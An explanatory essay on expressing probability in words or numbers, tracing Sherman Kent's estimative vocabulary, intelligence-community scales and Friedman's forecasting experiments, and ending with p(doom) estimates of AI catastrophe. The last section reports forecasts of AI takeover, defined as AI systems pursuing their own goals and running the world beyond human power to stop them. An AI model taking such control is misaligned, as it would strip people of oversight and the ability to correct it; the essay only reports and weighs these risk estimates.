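# Numbers and Words for Probability in AI Risk Forecasting and Communication

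## Sherman Kent and the words for odds

Anyone who warns of a danger has to say how likely it is, either in words, such as "likely" or "a serious possibility", or in numbers, such as 20 percent. Readers differ widely on what odds a given word means, while a number can make its author seem to know more than they do. People who study AI risk face this choice when they state a p(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. American intelligence officers faced it in the early 1950s, and much of today's argument repeats theirs.

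### Subjective probability and odds

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes that something is true or will happen. Unlike a frequency, such as the share of houses that burned down last year, it can apply to a single event, such as a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951. Even for a single event, the number has a meaning as a betting price. Someone whose probability is 0.65, or 65 percent, should regard 65 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens.

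Odds express a probability as a ratio. Odds of *a* to *b* in favour correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*), so 65 to 35 in favour is 65 percent, and three to one against is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. Conversely, a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p* in favour, so 80 percent is four to one in favour.

### The Yugoslav estimate

Sherman Kent was a Yale historian who went into wartime intelligence in 1941 and joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1950, as Davis (2002) relates in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*. He was deputy head and then head of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which produced papers giving policymakers the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies. In March 1951 one of these papers assessed the chance of an invasion of Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow. The paper's key judgement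 was that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

A few days later, as Kent recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, the senior panel that had worked over the text, the same question. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

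The differences between Board members' odds troubled Kent more than the State Department's misreading. One member put the chance of an attack at 20 percent and another at 80 percent, yet both had approved the same sentence. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months only appearing to agree. No attack came in 1951, but that did not show which member had judged best or prove the estimate wrong, since "serious possibility" fitted either outcome.

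### Kent's table

The 1964 essay opens with an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer first points to a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, a statement as close to fact as intelligence work gets, because the camera recorded it. The officer then says the airfield is "almost certainly" military. Only military aircraft stand on it and its buildings resemble those of known bases, which is strong but circumstantial evidence. Kent reckoned that it made the case about 90 percent of the way. Finally, the officer says the country could lengthen the runways and possibly, or probably, will. Hardly any evidence bears on that, and its government may not have decided, in which case no spy could find out the answer. Kent argued that judgements and guesses outnumber facts in the most important passages of intelligence reports, because rival states guard most closely the things analysts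 most want to know.

Kent and Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the Board, tried to fix the vocabulary for such judgements. They first assigned odds to 11 expressions, but soon saw this as folly. The evidence was too rough to support 11 distinctions. This fault is now usually called false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence or the forecaster's skill supports. Readers also would not have noticed such small differences between the words. So Kent and Foster started again with the numbers instead of the words, and divided the odds into five bands.

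| Expression | Centre | Give or take | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 | 2–12% |

Each band had accepted synonyms, such as "likely" and "we believe" for "probable", or "unlikely" and "we doubt" for "probably not".

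Kent proposed that estimates keep using words, which he called words of estimative probability, with numbers to define them. He wanted analysts to settle the odds first and then choose an expression from the matching band. He also had no objection to plain odds in the text. Davis records a deputy, R. Jack Smith, complaining that papers full of "2-to-1" and "50-50" were turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town". Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet.

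Kent reserved "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds cannot be estimated from the evidence. In a race with ten horses, it is possible that any of them will win, even one with three legs, but the odds against that horse are overwhelming and the writer should give them. There may be no odds to give for decisions that a secretive government has not yet made. The writer can then use "possible" to alert the reader to plan for a contingency whose likelihood nobody can state. Kent's first rule was therefore that the word takes no modifier. "Serious possibility" breaks this rule because the adjective hints at odds to which the writer has not committed. The rule also covers "may", "might" and "could", so it excludes "might well".

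This was a last resort. Davis reports that Kent thought "may" or "could" on its own meant only that the odds were above 0 and below 100 percent. Officials disliked hearing that something could not be estimated. Kent described a planner who must have figures for Chinese long-range missiles and threatens, if refused, to get them from people who know far less. In such cases the office avoided the word "estimate" and issued "intelligence assumptions for planning". It once overprinted its tables in red in case someone separated them from the warnings in the text.

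The table has no expression for probabilities between 12 and 20 percent or between 60 and 63 percent, so an analyst who gives an event one chance in six has no approved word for it. The essay is also slightly inconsistent about "unlikely". The word belongs to the band centred on 30 percent, but Kent's note to readers equates it with odds of about three to one against, or 25 percent. The difference falls within the band's margin and would seldom matter.

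In footnote 13 of the essay, Kent considers something important that has a 30 percent chance of being true. He regarded such a chance as "highly significant", but an analyst who follows the table must call it "improbable", which Kent conceded would probably sound much more negative than the writer intended. The only remedy he offered was to use more words. Moving the table's boundaries would not help, because people take "improbable" as a hint to stop worrying as well as a statement of odds.

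### The case for the poets

Kent called the colleagues who resisted him "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself, and admitted that he meant the label to sting. The poets had a good case. One of them told Kent that he was no mathematician and belonged with the sociologists, who try to give language a "bogus precision" through artificial definitions. This objection differs from the one that sank the 11-band table because it concerns the words and would hold even if the evidence were excellent. "Likely" gets its meaning from common use and from the sentence around it, and a chart on an office wall doesn't help a reader who has never seen it.

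The poets also argued that loose phrases were useful. A writer who says Khrushchev "may well" have had some idea in the back of his mind might have a hunch worth passing on but too little evidence to say "probably". Dropping "well" would slightly change the meaning, and dropping the whole sentence would keep the hunch from the policymaker. Kent called this fudging because it suggested odds without making the writer accountable for them, and the poets invited him to write something without any fudging.

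Kent conceded that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will miss an exact meaning however hard the writer works on it. A writer who aims only at a general impression may reach them when a precise writer can't. Kent added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." His table never became official. Some offices pasted it on their walls, many people laughed at it, and Kent gave up the idea of printing it in the back of every estimate. Even officers who liked definitions had incompatible ones. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent meant by "probable", and "probable" for his "almost certain".

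Still, the poets had no answer to the Yugoslav estimate. The Board members whose interpretations differed by 60 percentage points had gone over the sentence themselves, so careless reading could not explain the difference. An agreed definition would have exposed their disagreement before the paper went out.

### Wark's survey

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article to Kent's, David Wark tested how far people agree on what these words mean. He sent questionnaires to analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and a simpler version to policy staffs at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. He received replies from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. For each of 41 expressions, the analysts chose a figure from 0 to 100 in steps of ten or marked the expression "Not Applicable". Wark counted a consensus when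 at least 70 percent of respondents came within 10 points of the most frequent answer, and 16 of the 41 expressions met that standard.

| Expression | Most frequent answer (analysts / policy officers) | Share within 10 points (analysts / policy officers) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 / 90 | 99% / 94% |
| Probably | 75 / 70 | 90% / 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 / 20 | 80% / 79% |
| Possibly | 50 / 50 | 53% / 51% |
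| Serious possibility | 60 / 70 | 49% / 55% |

Most people already understood "probably" much as Kent defined it, which supports his definition. "Serious possibility" was as ambiguous as he had feared, with analysts' answers ranging from about 25 to 95 percent. Policy officers most often put it at 70 percent, whereas the State Department's planners in 1951 had taken it to mean far less than 65 percent. Policymakers' readings were therefore too inconsistent for a writer to correct for them.

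The answers for "unlikely" support footnote 13. Respondents agreed on a range of 10 to 30 percent, lower than the 20 to 40 percent in Kent's table, so an analyst who used the word for a 30 percent risk would have understated it to most of them. The figure of 50 for "possibly" is less informative than it seems, because Wark recorded the average when a respondent marked several figures. Anyone who shared Kent's view that "possible" covers nearly the whole scale would have counted as answering 50, the same as someone who took it to mean even odds.

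Wark acknowledged the survey's weaknesses. Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression, but people who disapproved of the exercise had probably not replied. Some offices disagreed with the general consensus. Respondents also judged most expressions on their own, which the poets thought misleading. As a check, Wark had analysts rate 17 sentences from real intelligence documents. For expressions rated both alone and in a sentence, the most frequent answers agreed within 10 points, though he did not consider this conclusive.

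### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Three years before Kent's essay, John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the episode from Peter Wyden's 1979 history. Although the Chiefs privately put the probability of success at about 30 percent, their written report gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, expected people to take that as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. The invasion failed, and in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

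The story comes from recollections after a disaster, when both sides had reason to blame the wording, and nobody can know whether "30 percent" would have stopped Kennedy. He heard higher odds than the Chiefs meant, the opposite of the 1951 misreading, in which the State Department heard lower odds than Kent meant. Under Kent's table, the Chiefs would have had to write that the plan would "probably not" succeed, and the discouraging tone that bothered Kent in footnote 13 would have helped the president.

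### The official scale

Analysts were still using verbs to express likelihood after Kent's death. Friedman and colleagues point out that the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes presented central claims with "we judge" and "we assess". Readers could learn little from these verbs except that its writers thought the claims were likely to be true. Kent had wanted "we judge" to mean "probably". In 2004 Congress made the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, responsible for analytic standards. ODNI issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The revised directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), includes a likelihood scale, which is a table that matches each probability word to a range of percentages.

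| One set of terms | Alternative set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who state a likelihood must use one of the two sets of terms, and a product that mixes them must include a note saying that the paired terms mean the same thing. Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from analytic confidence, which is how sound the basis for an estimate is. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fair coin. The probability of heads is only 50 percent, but most people would give that figure with high confidence.

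The seven ranges meet at their edges, which closes Kent's gaps, although a forecast of exactly 20 percent now fits both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Kent's 65 percent for Yugoslavia would be "likely", as would 56 or 79 percent. Later experiments measured how much accuracy forecasts lose through such rounding. The scale has no equivalent of Kent's unmodified "possible", and the directive tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. "Unlikely" has moved further from ordinary usage, as it now covers 20 to 45 percent, while Wark's respondents agreed on 10 to 30 percent. The charge of bogus precision applies at least as well to this scale as to Kent's when the reader does not have the table.

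Analysts do not always use the official list of terms. The 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American presidential election printed a similar list of 14 terms but, as Friedman and colleagues observe, used none of them in its key judgements, relying on "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, recalled that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he had written or edited followed the framework, which he called "restrictive and cumbersome". He added that analysts were "quite unlikely" to use it, by which he meant less than 30 percent of the time, though this is not the official definition of "unlikely".

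The directive was still in force in the summer of 2026. The Intelligence Community's website presents it as current, with its latest approval in June 2023. ODNI's *Policies* page lists it under a notice that all such policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 5 August, recommends a bill that would write the directive into law. Without such a law, the Director of National Intelligence can revise or drop the scale.

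## Tests of numbers against words

Kent and the poets argued mostly from experience. Apart from surveys of what probability words mean, hardly anyone tested their claims until the 2010s, when the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and several co-authors scored nearly a million forecasts and ran experiments with military officers and civilian officials. In *War and Chance* (2019), Friedman used this work to argue for stating odds openly in foreign policy.

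### Why officials avoid odds

Friedman divides people who object to stating odds into three groups. Agnostics think world politics is too complex for such estimates to be useful. James Mattis, a general and later defence secretary, wrote in 2008 that nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of a military action. Friedman replies that if this were strictly true, nobody could call one plan more promising than another, and there would be no point in debating policy. Milder agnostics accept rough estimates but doubt that finer ones are useful, a claim that can be tested with forecasting data. Rejectionists think that stating odds does harm, because figures make guesses look rigorous or expose analysts to unfair blame. Cynics think officials stay vague out of self-interest, to sell a policy or to escape responsibility for mistakes. Friedman, who spoke to hundreds of practitioners, believes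 such behaviour is uncommon below the highest levels of government and punditry.

His reply to all three is that a poor forecasting record makes it more important to keep whatever insight forecasters do have.

Even when numbers do not make a decision easier, they can show how far advisers disagree. In April 2011 President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 percent, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said about 60, and teams assigned to argue the sceptical case went as low as 30 or 40. Obama reportedly said that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". But he could ask why the estimates differed, whereas Kent's Board had hidden a similar spread behind a single phrase. According to his memoir, cited in Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic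 Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018), Morell told Obama that the counterterrorism officers trusted methods that had recently worked, while his own experience with Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. He recalled the exchange as important to the president's choice.

Friedman's *War and Chance* criticises Obama for treating the odds as fifty-fifty when his advisers' figures pointed to about two in three. A CIA analyst who reviewed it under a pen name (Heard, 2019) conceded that point but found the book's view of decision-making almost naively optimistic. Heard thought rivalry, existing commitments and domestic politics explain much of what Friedman treats as bad reasoning.

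### The best chance of success

In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan, telling Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success in this important mission". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that the best available chance may still be too small to justify the cost. Judging whether the cost was justified required knowing how much the troops would raise the chance of success, which McChrystal did not state in his report.

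An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose success is worth 100 units, any plan costs 30 units whether or not it works, and success is impossible without a plan. A plan with probability *p* of success then returns 100*p* units on average, so it breaks even at *p* = 30/100, or 30 percent. If three plans have chances of 10, 15 and 25 percent, even the best returns only 25 units on average, which is less than its cost. A plan with a 40 percent chance would be worth its cost. The Directive 203 scale calls both 25 and 40 percent "unlikely", so an analyst who uses only the official word doesn't tell the reader whether the plan is worth its cost. If the chance of success without any plan were 10 percent, the break-even point would rise to 40 percent, because only the increase in probability counts as the plan's benefit.

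In a lecture described in Hamilton College's *confronting the fog of war*, Friedman compared such advice to drug advertisements that promise a lower risk of heart attack without giving the initial risk. He also complained that officials argue over whether an action is necessary for a goal but forget to ask whether it would be sufficient.

Heard objected that governments seldom reopen a whole policy, so advisers naturally compare the options within it. A ranking is enough if the government has already decided to act and all the options cost about the same. But Obama could have refused the extra troops, and a ranking could not show whether he should. In another review of *War and Chance*, Purdue (2019) argued that better knowledge of the divisions in Iraqi society might have helped more than any probability, and that a threat nobody has thought of cannot enter the calculation. Both points are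 fair, since the break-even calculation is only as accurate as its estimates. Purdue also wondered whether Friedman's method would simply replace "very likely" with 80 percent.

### Probability and analytic confidence

Officials had trouble over Abbottabad partly because they confused probability with analytic confidence. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, later recalled a long discussion of "percentages of confidence". Someone who gives a 50 percent chance of heads in a coin toss should have high confidence in that estimate, but should have almost none when giving the same chance to a candidate in an election they haven't followed.

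An analyst can also be nearly certain of a judgement but have low confidence in it. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden had no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but his analysts found no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon, so he gave the judgement low confidence. Bush's policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike.

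Friedman and Zeckhauser divide analytic confidence into three parts, because a single label such as "moderate confidence" mixes considerations that bear on different decisions:

- Reliability of the evidence is how far an estimate rests on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's earlier assumptions.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how widely informed people could differ.
- Responsiveness to new information is how much further study might change the estimate in the time available.

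Responsiveness explains the timing of the bin Laden raid. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound. By the following spring the evidence was still circumstantial and his advisers still disagreed, but they had run out of practical ways to learn more, and each week of waiting raised the risk that the occupants would leave. Bush, by contrast, had time to keep watching the Syrian reactor because it was years away from producing weapons-grade material.

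Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use these distinctions by giving three invented decisions to 223 students at the National War College, most of them mid-career American officers. In one, analysts put the chance that hostages were in a certain compound at either 60 or 75 percent. The researchers also randomly varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how far they disagreed, and whether they expected to change their minds. Each of these three factors affected how the officials judged the decision.

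Readers therefore want to know how strong the evidence is, as well as the probability. A writer can provide both, for example by stating 70 percent and adding that the evidence is thin. If the writer gives only the number, readers may assume that the evidence is strong, which is one reason people accuse numerical forecasts of false precision.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives a 60 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2017 scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if he loses it and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if he doesn't. Lower scores are better. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random averages about a third. Researchers average scores over many questions because a single score means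 little. Even when 60 percent forecasts are well judged, the event doesn't happen in about four cases out of ten.

If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Rounding people's forecasts and scoring them again therefore tests the milder agnostics' view. If the fine detail is noise, rounding should not worsen the scores. If people are overconfident, rounding extreme forecasts towards the middle should even improve them.

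### What rounding loses

In a 2018 paper, Friedman and colleagues ran this test on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 380 yes-or-no questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

The researchers moved each forecast to the midpoint of the range it fell in and measured how much the Brier score worsened on each question. If a group's score rose from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding error was 25 percent. They tried four sets of ranges. The first had two ranges, likely and unlikely, which stood for verbs such as "we judge". The second had three, for low, moderate and high confidence. The third had seven equal ranges, as in some intelligence estimates, and the fourth had the seven unequal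 ranges of Directive 203.

| Ranges | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 scale | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three ranges | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two ranges | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers in each year of the tournament. For forecasters as a whole, using the official scale reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent, which is a weak reason to replace it. The serious losses of accuracy came from the vaguer language that analysts used in the 2002 estimate on Iraq and the 2017 assessment of Russian interference.

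The 562 percent figure is an average of percentage changes on separate questions, and a percentage change can be enormous when the starting score is close to zero. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and it does not happen, the score is 0.02², or 0.0004. With only two ranges, the forecast moves to 25 percent and the score becomes 0.0625, about 156 times as large, although it rises by only about 0.06. Superforecasters had many scores near zero, with a median of 0.032 and a mean of 0.093 before rounding. A few such questions pull up the mean change, so the median change better describes a typical question. Even by the median, two ranges more than doubled the superforecasters' scores.

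Small probabilities also explain why the Directive 203 scale did so much better than seven equal ranges. A forecast of 2 percent becomes 7 percent in the lowest equal range, which runs from 0 to 14 percent, but only about 3 percent in the directive's lowest range.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal ranges a person's forecasts could support before extra detail stopped making a measurable difference. The average superforecaster could support 11.3, slightly more than the 11 expressions in a table that Kent had abandoned as folly. Most forecasters could support fewer. When the researchers did the same calculation for each question, the average was 6.1 ranges, and more than seven were useful on only 42 percent of questions. Rounding the most extreme forecasts of people who were not superforecasters slightly improved the median score, which suggests that they were often overconfident.

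Forecasting skill, the number of questions answered, teamwork and an hour of training in probability predicted who benefited from precision, but education, numeracy and style of thinking did not. The project had assigned teamwork and training at random. An analyst who identifies with Kent's poets, who preferred words to numbers, may therefore still be able to use numbers well.

The study has important limits. It simulated verbal forecasts by rounding numerical ones, on the assumption that readers take the midpoint of a range. Real readers differ widely in how they interpret such words, and their misreadings would add to the losses. The forecasters were volunteers, and they made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. The losses were similar for longer and shorter horizons, but no forecast was for an event many years ahead, and every question had an answer the organisers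 could check. The study therefore cannot show whether precision helps with an event that is decades away or has no precedent, such as an AI catastrophe.

### Readers of numbers

Rejectionists predict that numbers will make guesses seem more authoritative than they are and make leaders rash. In the first of their two 2017 experiments, Friedman and colleagues tested this on 407 national security officials and 1,458 of the study's 3,017 online respondents. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces, and were randomly assigned to see the odds either in words or in matching percentages. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

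One group of 199 officials read only the hostage case. Support for the raid averaged 5.33 among those who saw words and 4.52 among those who saw numbers, while support for waiting averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials read all three cases, and numbers lowered their support overall by 0.10 points, which was not significant. The only significant change in this group was a drop of 0.92 in the version of the hostage case that the first group had read. Numbers also made the online respondents more cautious, by 0.45 points on average.

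The evidence that numbers make officials cautious comes mainly from one scenario, in which analysts gave a 65 percent chance that the hostages were in the compound and an 80 percent chance that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were there. A reader given these numbers can multiply them and see that the chance of a rescue is 52 percent. "Likely" and "very likely" may sound more promising together, but the experiment did not test this explanation, and readers may instead be reluctant to act on figures. Caution also does not always lead to better decisions. No version of any case consistently supported the fear that numbers push people into action.

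### Writers of numbers

The second experiment's results were less favorable to Friedman's position. The same 208 officials and another group of online respondents judged the chances that 35 statements were true. Most concerned facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Half the participants answered in percentages and half chose from seven expressions. To compare the two fairly, Friedman and colleagues converted each expression to the average of the percentages people had stated within its range on that question. They rounded the numerical answers in the same way, which removed any benefit from fine detail.

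Officials who used numbers scored 14 percent worse than those who used words, and online respondents 11 percent worse. The officials' gap shrank to between 6 and 11 percent when the researchers gave the words other numerical values. People who used numbers did worse because they were too certain. Officials' numerical answers were an average of 26 percentage points from 50, compared with 19 for their verbal answers. Someone who is fairly sure may start from 100 percent and come down only to 95, whereas "very likely" on the official scale reaches down to 80. People may also have avoided "remote" and "almost certain" because they did not realise how much those terms covered, which would have made them seem better calibrated than they were.

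Among participants who scored above the median, the gap was not significant. The researchers took this as a sign that training or effort could remove the problem. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because dropping the worst scorers from both groups would narrow almost any gap between them.

These results are compatible with the rounding study. Rounding discards information from an existing numerical forecast, while the experiment shows that asking untrained people for numbers can make the forecast itself worse. An organisation could lose more from its analysts' overconfidence than it gains from their precision, at least until they have practised.

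### Overconfidence and two minutes of training

Friedman measured the overconfidence in a much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). In surveys between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 countries made more than 60,000 judgements. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

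The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent for every statement. They had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely tended to be true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out its benefit to their scores. 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

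The officials also gave too high a chance to whichever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent.

Officials were still overconfident when they used words. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 percent of the time, although their scale defined that term as a probability of about 86 percent or higher.

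Before some of the surveys, Friedman showed a random half of the participants how overconfident earlier groups had been. These participants spent an average of two minutes on the material and scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not seen it. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less certain answers. The average official who saw the material would still have done better by answering 50 percent to every question. The surveys did not follow participants over time, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts.

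The surveys captured quick intuitions, and professional analysts may do better when they have time and colleagues to check their work. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found that the analysts had been too cautious. Friedman suggests that analysts' organisations may curb their natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it.

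## Putting a number on AI catastrophe

The officials in Friedman's surveys could learn that they were overconfident because he knew the right answers. Estimates of p(doom) can't be checked this way. A catastrophe might leave nobody alive to score the forecasts, and if none has happened by 2100, most of today's forecasters will be dead by then. People still publish estimates, which range from well under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, partly because they disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

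### Which event, by when, and on what condition

People use the term p(doom) half-jokingly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *p(doom)*, recalls a workshop where people introduced themselves by giving their name and their p(doom). "Doom" can mean that everyone dies, that most people die, or that people live on in a world that AI systems control. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, gave three figures that could each be called his p(doom): a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in that same period.

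Forecasts of catastrophe differ in their conditions as well as in the event they describe. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving this century, and doom a 30 percent chance if it does, has a p(doom) of 3 percent from superintelligence but could truthfully quote the conditional figure of 30 percent. Forecasts also differ in what they assume about prevention, and a low estimate that assumes people will take precautions is not a reason to abandon them. Christiano thought the risk of takeover by AI systems that humans build would rise from 15 percent to about 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid it.

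The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, put two differently defined questions to the same people in 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, report the medians:

| Question | "Skeptics" | "Concerned" |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being or extinction within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

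The skeptics' answer to the second question is 250 times their answer to the first. The two groups nearly agree on the second question but differ widely on the first. A journalist could truthfully report that AI skeptics put the risk at 30 percent or at about one in 800, depending on the question. By comparison, analysts in Wark's survey interpreted "serious possibility" as anything from about 25 to 95 percent, a roughly fourfold range.

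### The tournament and the debate that followed

FRI's best-known figures come from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. About half were superforecasters and the rest were specialists in various risks. A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute gives these medians for AI:

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
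|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The 3 percent figure comes from only 29 AI experts. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters who replied gave a median probability of 0.225 percent for AI-caused extinction by 2100. Their median rose to 1 percent when they were told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. This second question was about human extinction and did not name AI as the cause, so the two answers are not strictly comparable.

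*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. FRI then recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, and had them argue for eight weeks in spring 2023. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the debate. FRI had chosen these people because they disagreed, so their medians do not represent experts or superforecasters in general.

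The concerned group and the skeptics could each summarise the other's case well, and both gave roughly a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. They differed over what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

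Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* provides some evidence of the forecasters' skill. It compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and AI experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

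Being wrong about the speed of AI progress is a reason to revisit a risk estimate that depends on it, but it doesn't show that 0.38 percent is too low, because the risk also depends on how dangerous the resulting systems would be. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with a person's estimates of long-run risk.

### "High risk" in 2026

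Newer estimates are mostly higher, though they come from different people answering different questions. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential security, and so already took the danger seriously, gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that 272 AI experts surveyed in late 2025 saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. In FRI's tournament, "catastrophic" meant the deaths of a tenth of humanity, but this survey covered 24 kinds of risk, including familiar ones, so the outcomes it counted need not be that deadly.

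Christiano first described the risk in words rather than numbers. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that when Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In a Toronto lecture that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems are pursuing goals and running the world, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. He was less precise about the probability. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he found it hard to say what "high" meant, but called takeover "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible.

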